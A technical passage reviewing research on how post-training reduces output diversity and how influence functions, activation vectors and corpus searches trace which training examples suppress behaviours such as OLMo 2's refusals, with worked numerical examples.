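Unlike an unlearned token, variety is present in the base model and falls during later training, so checkpoints can show when it is lost. Researchers have nevertheless blamed different stages. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with versions that had also been through RLHF, a common form of preference training. RLHF fits a reward model to people's choices between replies, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives the LLaMA's replies. In samples of 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for a given input, but it also improved the model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of input.

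*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, found that the damage came earlier, during fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. As models' first attempts improved, their chance of finding the right answer in several attempts fell quickly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. Olmo 3 suggests that the results disagree because of how varied the fine-tuning data was. Its reasoning version learned from the answers of only two other models and lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, whereas its chat version learned from a broader set of sources and still had variety for preference training to remove.

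The result also depends on how variety is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) distinguishes variety in the prediction of each token from variety in whole outputs, and finds that fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* suggested that this could happen because a model may have many alternative wordings that all lead to the same outcome. Olmo 3's stories fit that explanation. Between the base model and the finished reasoning version, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An investigator who counted only distinct phrases would have missed the loss of varied meaning.

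Preference training can remove variety without any example that condemns the answers it removes. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of training on a reward r with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × e^(β r(answer))

A larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model tells two jokes equally often, and raters like the first slightly more, so its reward is 0.1 higher. With β = 10, the first joke's share rises to 73%. With β = 50, it rises to 99.3%, so the model almost never tells the second joke, even though raters thought it was nearly as good.

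Dierking and colleagues also tested how far this loss of variety goes. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of three models towards one end, then tested each checkpoint with a neutral prompt, to see its default answer, and with an instruction to answer from the opposite point of view, to see whether it still could. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models gave the favoured answer to almost every neutral prompt after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposite view on request, even on subjects absent from the training questions. Preference training and reinforcement learning also had both effects.

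Most failures to follow the instruction occurred because the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Only a small share were outright refusals. Fine-tuning on questions solely about which answer matched which view restored much of the models' ability to follow instructions, while their default answers mostly stayed the same. It is hard to say whether this uncovered a suppressed ability or taught it again, since the questions supplied the distinction the models had stopped making. The experiment also used deliberately one-sided training, whereas commercial models learn from many objectives at once.

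Variety is hard to recover without further training. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that changing the sampling and prompts was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Olmo 3 reasoning model's step-by-step reasoning to test whether that format was restricting its answers. Accuracy fell on hard problems, but variety did not return, although it rose slightly in stories.

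Changes to training look more promising. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on text from several models preserved more variety, which supports the explanation based on Olmo 3's data. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes changes to preference training, including one that treats similarly good replies as ties instead of marking one as worse. Broader data may not be enough on its own. Olmo 3's chat version had more varied sources than the reasoning version and lost its variety later, but it ended up with slightly less variety.

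## Estimating which training examples suppress a behaviour

OLMo 2's preference training used 378,341 pairs, so leaving out each pair in turn to see whether the refusals return would take 378,341 training runs. Even more runs might be needed, because results also vary by chance from run to run. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to measure the effects of removing 50 single examples from the training data of a small GPT-2 model, which was trained on 1,024 short passages, because each comparison needed 50 random seeds. Investigators therefore usually estimate the effect of removing an example, and retrain only to test the groups of examples that look most suspicious.

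### The influence function

Most of these estimates descend from the influence function, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. For a missing behaviour, a suitable target measure is the log-odds of the expected answer over the one the model actually gives:

m = log P(expected answer | prompt) − log P(actual answer | prompt)

This is the earlier contrast between compliance and refusal with the sign reversed, so it increases as the missing behaviour becomes more likely. The investigator has to supply the expected answer, for example by writing a refusal or taking one from an earlier checkpoint.

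Let L_i be the loss on training example i, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a fine-tuning example, it is minus the log-probability of the example's reply. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the sum of all the losses, and someone then gives example i a little extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradients still have to cancel:

Σ_j ∇L_j(θ) + ε ∇L_i(θ) = 0

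Differentiating this at ε = 0 gives the rate at which the minimum moves:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L_i

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Where it curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and example i can move them only a little. Removing the example means setting ε to −1, so the parameters move by about H⁻¹ ∇L_i. Multiplying by the gradient of the target measure gives the estimate:

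effect on m of removing example i ≈ ∇m · H⁻¹ ∇L_i

If the result is positive, removing example i makes the missing behaviour more likely, so i suppresses it. If the result is negative, i supports the behaviour.

Published scores often have the opposite sign. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, calculates the effect of giving an example more weight, so suppressing examples have negative scores. The sign flips again if the target is the loss on the expected answer instead of its log-probability. An investigator who misreads the sign will remove the examples that teach the behaviour.

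Because m is a difference, a training example's effect on m is its effect on the expected answer minus its effect on the actual one. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the influence contrast and uses it to look for the training sentences that teach a model to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". Both sentences are about a boy getting hurt, so the subtraction removes most of the influence of text that only shares that topic. Ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone did nearly as well as the contrast for facts, but was not good enough for this kind of grammar.

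### A model with one parameter and ten examples

Suppose a model learns from ten replies to the same request, four of which refuse and six of which comply. Its only parameter, θ, is the log-odds that it refuses. Training makes the refusal rate, p, match the data, so p = 0.4 and θ = log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.405.

The target measure is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The loss has a gradient of p = 0.4 on each complying example and −(1 − p) = −0.6 on each refusing one. The curvature is H = 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The estimated effect of removing one complying example is therefore

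0.4 / 2.4 = 0.167

Retraining on the other nine examples would give θ = log(4/5), a true rise of 0.182. Adding a refusal that was not in the data corresponds to ε = +1, which gives an estimated rise of 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25. The true rise is log(5/6) − log(4/6) = 0.223.

| Change to the data | Estimated rise in log-odds | True rise | New refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one complying example | 0.167 | 0.182 | 44% |
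| Add one refusing example | 0.250 | 0.223 | 45% |
| Change one complying example to a refusal | 0.417 | 0.405 | 50% |
| Remove three complying examples | 0.500 | 0.693 | 57% |
| Remove five complying examples | 0.833 | 1.792 | 80% |
| Remove all six complying examples | 1.000 | Unbounded | 100% |

The calculation for the added refusal needed only that example's gradient, so scoring a hypothetical document takes no more compute than scoring one from the training set.

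Estimates for groups of examples are less reliable. The formula adds up the members' separate effects, so every complying example counts for 0.167 however many have already been removed. But each removal leaves fewer complying examples to counter the refusals, so the next removal has a larger effect. With all six removed, nothing in the data favours compliance, and the log-odds of refusal keep rising as long as training continues. The error depends on the share of the data removed. With 4,000 refusing and 6,000 complying examples, removing 3,000 of the complying ones would again have an estimated effect of 0.5 and a true effect of 0.693. This is a problem on large datasets, where one example rarely makes a visible difference and investigators mostly want to know about groups.

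### How the main methods approximate it

A large language model's H is far too big to invert, so practical methods simplify it or avoid it.

The crudest simplification ignores the curvature and multiplies the two gradients directly. In the one-parameter model this changes only the scale of the estimates, but with many parameters it can also change their order. *EK-FAC* uses an approximate curvature. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC is a version that needs less computation because it skips a final correction.

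EK-FAC also inherits the assumption that training stopped at a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that language models usually meet neither condition. Standard fixes, such as adding a constant to the curvature, make the calculation possible, but the result no longer corresponds exactly to the effect of removing an example and retraining.

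*TRAK* compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers with a random projection and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters and averages the results over several trained models. It works well to the extent that removing data changes the parameters little enough for the linear approximation to hold. TrackStar, a later method for pretraining data, also uses compressed gradients.

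*TracIn* needs no minimum and no curvature. It compares the gradients at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate:

contribution of example i to m ≈ −Σ η_c ∇m(θ_c) · ∇L_i(θ_c)

The sum runs over the checkpoints c. A negative total means that training on the example lowered the target. The method counts each effect at its original size, ignoring whether later training enlarged or undid it. *LESS* adapts this approach to fine-tuning with Adam, the family of optimizers used to train most language models.

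Methods based on *unrolled training* follow each example's effect on the parameters to the end of training, using the step-by-step calculation that Zhang and colleagues apply to whole stages. The result describes one particular training run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that the largest correctable error came from existing formulas that assumed plain stochastic gradient descent for models trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step.

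Unrolling can also estimate an example's influence across training stages. To estimate how a fine-tuning example affects refusals measured after reinforcement learning, the calculation tracks the difference the example made through every step of preference training and reinforcement learning, using each stage's own loss and learning rate. It replays these later stages on their recorded data. This is reasonable for a fixed set of preference pairs, but less so for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training text and a slightly different model would have generated different text.

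*Datamodels* do without gradients. The investigator trains thousands of models on random subsets of the data, measures the target for each, and fits a formula with one weight per example:

m ≈ b + Σ w_i × (1 if example i was in the subset, otherwise 0)

A negative weight indicates that an example suppresses the behaviour. Because the results come from real training runs, the method doesn't have to assume that the model is at a minimum of the training loss. The formula does assume that the effects of examples add up, which they don't in the ten-example model. The method also needs thousands of training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

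*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which starts from the answer. It trains a finished model briefly towards an answer and, separately, away from it, then ranks training examples by how much their losses changed. Removing the 100 highest-ranked examples and retraining raised the loss on the answer more than removing those chosen by three rival methods, although the test covered only four generated sentences and a small model. The score is the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't distinguish examples that suppress an answer from those that support it. An investigator studying a missing behaviour would have to keep the sign of the change to tell them apart.

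### How accurate the estimates are

For short training runs, unrolled estimates can rank examples well. Deng and colleagues measured the rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering, between their corrected estimates and the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, the correlation was 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the learning rate, compared with 0.37 to 0.48 when the estimates assumed the wrong optimizer. For Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. In tests on small image models, errors also grew with the number of training steps remaining, so examples from early in a long run are the hardest to judge.

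Other tests measure whether a method can find training text that is known to matter. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could detect that contained a certain kind of grammar or a certain fact, and trained small GPT-2-style models with and without those sentences. They kept the test items that only the model trained on all the data got right, then measured what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each item came from the removed set. With the best method, this share was up to 86% for one kind of grammar, but only 30% for "himself" and "herself" and at most 35% for facts. A keyword search that doesn't use the model found the "himself" and "herself" sentences every time.

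The method may have worked even if the share is low. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France. Those sentences may well have helped, because removing the sentences that mention both names, along with some that mention just one, lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points.

Removing sentences also corrected some wrong answers. In one of Sindlinger and colleagues' examples, the full model failed to choose Prague from a list as the capital of the Czech Republic, but succeeded after they filtered out text about Warsaw. That text had apparently made Warsaw a strong candidate for any question about a capital. If so, correct sentences about Poland suppressed a correct answer about the Czech Republic, and a search for false statements about Prague would have missed them.

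Training examples are harder to trace when many of them teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each one. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC dropped from 70% to 45%. Suppressing examples in real training data are likely to be repetitive too.

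Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to documents' averaged scores, in which a few informative tokens disappear among many irrelevant ones. They also blame the loss function. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss is related to the gradient of the token's log-odds against all other tokens:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log [p / (1 − p)])

The ordinary gradient for a token includes the factor (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. When p is 0.99, this factor makes the gradient a hundred times smaller, so an example that the model has learned thoroughly can get a tiny score even if it taught the behaviour. Yu and colleagues drop the factor and, in most tests, score each document by its ten strongest tokens. In one case this raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100%. They also removed top-ranked documents from an existing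 collection of facts and retrained the model. With TRAK, accuracy fell by 8% using the ordinary gradient and by 40% using the new one. With EK-FAC, it fell by 30% without either change and by 46% with both.

The new scores are useful for ranking but no longer estimate the size of an effect. In the ten-example model, every gradient would become 1 or −1, and the estimate for removing one complying example would be 0.417, more than twice the true value.

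These studies mostly look for the examples that taught a model something it can do. Luo and colleagues come closer to studying a missing behaviour. They wanted models to decline questions that have no known answer, and used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that encouraged or discouraged this. In one example ranked as discouraging it, the prompt asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply offers vague similarities.

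According to the influence function, deleting the discouraging examples should have made the four models decline more often. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of the data and found that the effects were unstable and sometimes made the models decline less often. Doubling the weight of the encouraging examples was no more reliable. Replacing the replies in the selected examples with ones that decline made the models decline more often, and had a larger effect than the same replacement in random examples. They report a similar pattern for safety refusals. The ranking therefore located prompts where a new reply has a large effect. But the rewritten replies teach the missing behaviour directly, so this result doesn't show that the old replies had suppressed it.

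Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence estimates to find the text that helps small models form induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in a document. Deleting the highest-ranked samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed these components, but the models eventually reached about the same level. Deleting random samples had little effect. A behaviour missing from an early checkpoint may likewise appear later, and an example that seems to suppress it may only delay it.

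### The pairs behind OLMo 2's lost refusals

For OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri ranked the preference pairs by comparing activations instead of gradients. They gave the checkpoint from before preference training two replies to the same prompt, a refusal of its own and a harmful reply from the later version, and averaged the activations over each reply. The difference between the averages is a behaviour vector:

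v(behaviour) = activations(harmful reply) − activations(refusal)

Each preference pair has a vector of the same kind:

v(pair) = activations(accepted reply) − activations(rejected reply)

The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if the pair points the same way as the change in behaviour, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the pair points the opposite way. This assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a roughly constant direction in the activations, and that training on a pair moves the model along that pair's vector.

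They discovered the lost refusals with these vectors, without knowing what to look for. They took random samples of users' prompts and of pairs, computed the cosine between each prompt's vector and each pair's vector, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. Some groups reflected harmless changes, such as the later version learning to put its headings in bold. Another group contained detailed harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later one complied with. This group was associated with pairs in which the compliant response was preferred, while pairs in which a refusal was correctly preferred pointed in the opposite direction.

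To trace the behaviour more precisely, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 for which only the later version gave harmful replies, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. They averaged the 150 behaviour vectors and added the average to the earlier version's activations. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 0 to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction, but hardly changed on those without one. This confirmed that the vector represented the specific behaviour and not harmfulness in general.

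They then ranked all 378,341 pairs and retrained the model after removing the highest-ranked pairs or switching their accepted and rejected replies. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with LESS and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted reply was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies, which was 7.6% with the original data.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
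|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Activation vectors | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Language-model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Removing 30,000 pairs ranked with the activation vectors cut harmful replies by about 63%, and switching them cut harmful replies by 78%. The top-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests with the wrong reply marked as preferred, so inspecting the data supports the retraining results. These pairs directly oppose the expected behaviour, which may be why deletion worked here but not in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

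Switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate to 5.0%, so some of the 78% has another cause. Reversing so many preferences probably weakens the effect of the whole stage. Switching pairs chosen by the vectors' ranking also lowered the GSM8K maths score from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised needless refusals from 6.8% to 11.2%. Removing them instead did not lower the maths score and raised needless refusals to 9.2%.

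The vectors did best with the largest number of pairs, but LESS and the judge were better at choosing the first 3,000. Small differences in the table mean little, because the published margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Removing random pairs also moved the rate by more than half a point in both directions.

The vectors have a clearer advantage in cost. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing with the vectors, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the work of finding the 150 prompts, which LESS also needed.

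The pairs also record which of the 20 models wrote each reply, and accepted replies from some models were much more common near the top of the ranking than those from others. Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four most over-represented models and retrained. When they used a variant of the ranking that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately, harmful replies fell to 1.2%, an 85% reduction, and the maths score did not fall. This change was much less selective, since it would have removed about 75,000 pairs if the 20 models had contributed equally.

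All these results are for groups of pairs, so they don't show that any single pair suppressed refusals. They also come from one family of models and one behaviour. The method requires both replies that show the behaviour and replies that don't. OLMo 2's earlier checkpoint supplied the refusals, but if no checkpoint shows a behaviour, someone would have to write the replies that show it.

### Searching by described features

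A list of thousands of high-scoring examples does not show what they have in common. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for that common feature directly. They argue that developers assemble training data in chunks, each meant to teach one thing, and that models also learn accidental associations between a chunk's style and the behaviour it teaches.

Their tool TURF first uses a language model to describe each training prompt and each reply in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given a faulty reply, it picks out the phrases that capture the fault and retrieves the 1,000 most similar phrases from the training replies. It then counts how often each feature appears in the prompts paired with those replies. The most frequent feature that also occurs in the prompt behind the faulty reply is the suspected trigger. Because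 the search begins with a reply, someone investigating a missing behaviour has to start from what the model did instead.

Murray and colleagues applied TURF to Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 sometimes rejects true premises. If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not. Its fine-tuning data include about 250 questions about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, with replies that reject the premise. The model had learned to reject questions of this form. Removing these examples reduced the false rejections, and so did adding questions of the same form about real inventions. In every case, the model still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

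One repair removes examples that discouraged a correct answer, and the other adds examples that were missing. These repairs suggest different explanations, but both explanations accurately describe an unbalanced set of questions. Other data also contributed, since leaving out the whole collection of about 11,000 prompts that included the 250 lowered the rate of false rejections further.

A prompt's layout can suppress a behaviour, even when the prompt's subject does not. Tülu 3's training data include information-extraction exercises with a distinctive layout and one-word answers. When Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average and often left out its working. Its accuracy dropped by 14%. The comparison model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

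The counts need a baseline, because a feature that occurs in 80% of all training prompts will appear in about 800 of any 1,000, whatever the model learned from it. Such a comparison exists for Tülu 3's habit of answering elaborately worded questions with code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The search also covers only fine-tuning data, but the replies came from the finished model, and Murray and colleagues found early signs that reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what fine-tuning taught.

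### Suppression without an opposing example

Preference training can make a behaviour rarer even when no pair in the data favours a reply without it over one with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used for OLMo 2, widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the accepted and rejected replies, but the accepted reply need not become more likely. If the two log-probabilities start at −20 and −25 and end at −22 and −40, the gap grows from 5 to 18, but the accepted reply becomes about seven times less likely. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which both replies lost probability throughout training, and the lost probability went to replies outside the data.

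Ren and Sutherland (2025) describe where the probability taken from a token tends to go, which they call the squeezing effect. A model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that when training lowers one token's score, the other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely of these tokens gains the most probability, and the rest can lose some.

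Suppose a reply can start with one of four words, and training pushes down the rarest, "Ugh". With a step size of 1, the scores of the other words rise by their own probabilities and that of "Ugh" falls by 0.99:

| First word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 70% | 80.3% |
| Sorry | 20% | 13.9% |
| Well | 9% | 5.6% |
| Ugh | 1% | 0.2% |

Refusals that start with "Sorry" have become rarer, although the example did not involve refusing. Under Dierking and colleagues' formula for preference training, the ratio between the probabilities of two replies stays the same if their rewards are equal. Here "Sure" goes from 3.5 to 5.8 times as likely as "Sorry", even though nobody preferred it.

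The result is different if the rejected word is common. If "Ugh" starts at 50% and the other words share the rest in the same proportions, the same kind of step raises "Sorry" from 10% to about 11.5%, because lowering "Ugh" frees far more probability for the other words. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore recommends weakening the push against a rejected reply only once that reply has become very unlikely.

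The table also leaves out the accepted reply. If the accepted and rejected replies differ at this word, the push towards one cancels the side effects of the push against the other, and the scores of the remaining words do not change. After that word, the preceding text differs between the two replies, so the pushes no longer cancel. Because the model uses the same parameters at every position, a shift at one point in a reply can also spread to others. *MaPPO* (2025) describes the overall result as draining probability from every reply except the most probable one.

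Pairs that squeeze out refusals count as suppressing examples, since removing them would make refusals more likely. But nothing in their text would lead a reader, a keyword search or a toxicity judge to select them. Gradient-based methods can in principle detect them, although the effect may be spread over so many thousands of pairs that no single score stands out. A simpler check is to track the log-probability of the expected reply during the training stage, along with those of accepted replies, rejected replies and a few unrelated ones. If nearly all of them fall while the probability of the model's top reply rises, squeezing is a probable cause, and the investigator can retrain with a weaker penalty on replies that already have low probability.

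## Finding what the training data lack

A ranking of training examples always puts some at the top, even if none of them caused the problem. The trial version of Olmo 3 that could not fill in missing code was apparently never trained on the exercises it needed. Some documents would still have ranked as the worst suppressors of that skill, but deleting them would have achieved little. An influence estimate can score a document from outside the training set, but someone has to write or find that document first.

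The investigator therefore starts from a guess about what is missing and searches the corpus to check whether such text is rare or absent. If another model has the behaviour and its data are public, comparing the two datasets may suggest what to add. The investigator then trains a copy of the failing model with the addition, measures the behaviour, and repeats this with larger and smaller amounts. For code infilling, this would mean adding exercises to the failing mix and recording how many it takes to match the final mix's score.

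### What a search can rule out

The simplest method is to search for an exact string. Tools such as infini-gram and OLMoTrace do this in corpora of trillions of tokens. If the search finds nothing, the phrase never occurs in the corpus, but the same idea may still appear in other words. For example, a search for "the bridge opened in 1932" will not find "traffic first crossed it in 1932", which can state the same fact.

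Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, search by meaning. Their method looks for outputs that have no counterpart in the pretraining data. It splits the corpus into chunks of up to 512 tokens and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a given text, a program retrieves the 100 closest chunks, and a second model compares them with the text in finer detail. The similarity of the best match, adjusted for length, is hard to interpret alone, so Davydov and colleagues divide it by the average for human writing that is not in the corpus:

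ratio = similarity of the text's best match / average for new human writing

A ratio below 1 means that the text is further from anything in the corpus than new human writing typically is.

An investigator studying a missing behaviour could apply this test to the expected answer. A low ratio would support the claim that the pretraining data had nothing like it, but would not show that this caused the failure, because models also produce correct answers without a close match. For example, when Davydov and colleagues asked the small open model SmolLM2 what happens if you swallow gum, the instruction-tuned version gave an answer that they counted as correct but that was 49% less similar to the corpus than the reference answer was. Some of that difference may come from the instruction data, which their index did not cover.

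Searching by meaning is also less suited to behaviours that depend on form. It is designed to be insensitive to style, which helps when the missing item is a fact, but it may rate a program with its middle cut out as very similar to the complete program. The method also needs a public corpus and a lot of storage (about 20 terabytes for the SmolLM models), and Davydov and colleagues warn that similarity does not measure causal influence.

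### Facts that are present but rare

A fact can be in the training data and still be too rare for the model to learn. For each of a set of trivia questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "Where was Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

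These counts are rough. Of 300 counted documents that Kandpal and colleagues read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained part of that information. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest counted documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves.

To test whether the documents mattered, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained a second model without the documents they had counted for a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions with many supporting documents, but only slightly worse on questions with few, because the first model had already failed most of those. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which probably explains a small part of the drop.

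The study measures scarcity rather than absence, because Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero. A zero probably meant that their program had failed to recognise a name. Counts for the same questions correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 across different corpora, so two models trained on different web crawls will tend to lack the same facts. This makes it harder to find a useful model for comparison.

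### Which parts of a corpus support an ability

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) estimated which parts of Olmo 3's pretraining data support reasoning, which can't be traced by counting pairs of names. They sorted web pages and PDFs into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. They used gradients to estimate each document's influence on four tests and averaged the scores within each group, because scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret.

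The project page *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) reports that group scores for SocialIQA, the test of everyday social reasoning, correlated at 0.22 or less with those for science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Scores for those three tests correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The group that most supported SocialIQA was labelled customer-support text about literature, although its documents are short and full of dialogue. The same group had negative scores on the other three tests.

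Matlin and colleagues checked these estimates by making the model unlearn the most influential documents in each topic, then comparing the effect with that of unlearning random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents lowered the SocialIQA score by 1.6 percentage points more. The difference was 0.2 points or less for the two knowledge tests, and for science reasoning, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage. The experiment therefore clearly supports the estimates for only one of the four tests.

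Estimates like these could help someone choose what data to add. If a model reasons poorly about people and its data contain little dialogue, dialogue is a sensible candidate. But Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), the Olmo developer's account of the study, cautions that the results are not a simple recipe such as adding more literature. The largest group was more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a high average score shows that a typical document in a group helps, but the group may still have contributed little in total. The estimates also don't cover text that was left out of the training data.

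### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Even when a search finds a fact in the training data, the way the data present it can still cause the failure. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked them the same kinds of questions about the other half.

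With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. A larger model that saw each person 1,350 times also failed, whichever fine-tuning settings Allen-Zhu and Li tried. Restating the same facts during pretraining made a large difference:

| Biographies per person in pretraining | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
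|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's activations partway through a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could hardly identify the employer until just before the text named it. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than to the person's name. A question supplies only the name. With two reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified the employer at the first position tested 93% of the time, and with five it did so 99.9% of the time.

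These models failed because of their pretraining, and fine-tuning could not repair the problem. Calderon and colleagues' test would still have classified the facts as stored but not recalled, which usually points to a cause in later training. A corpus search would have revealed the problem only if the investigator had counted how many different ways the corpus stated each fact.

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li kept one biography per person but mixed the questions about the first half of the people into pretraining. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the second half correctly. Accuracy also rose for people with a single biography when other people in the data had several varied ones. Added data can therefore help a model recall a fact without mentioning that fact.

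### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the original order.

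| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For facts that appeared in training only with the name first, the model gave the right name no higher log-probability than a random name when prompted with the description. This is stronger evidence of a gap than the zero score. The model could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so it could make the inference. Training on other facts in both orders did not teach it to reverse the facts it had seen in only one.

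The same pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

One remedy is to change the data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models given ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

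Changing the training objective also works. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested objectives that hide parts of a text and train the model to restore them. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, one such model scored 86.4% and another 45.0%, while a model trained the ordinary way scored close to 0%. When they never hid the name, so the model never had to predict it from the description, the score fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this.

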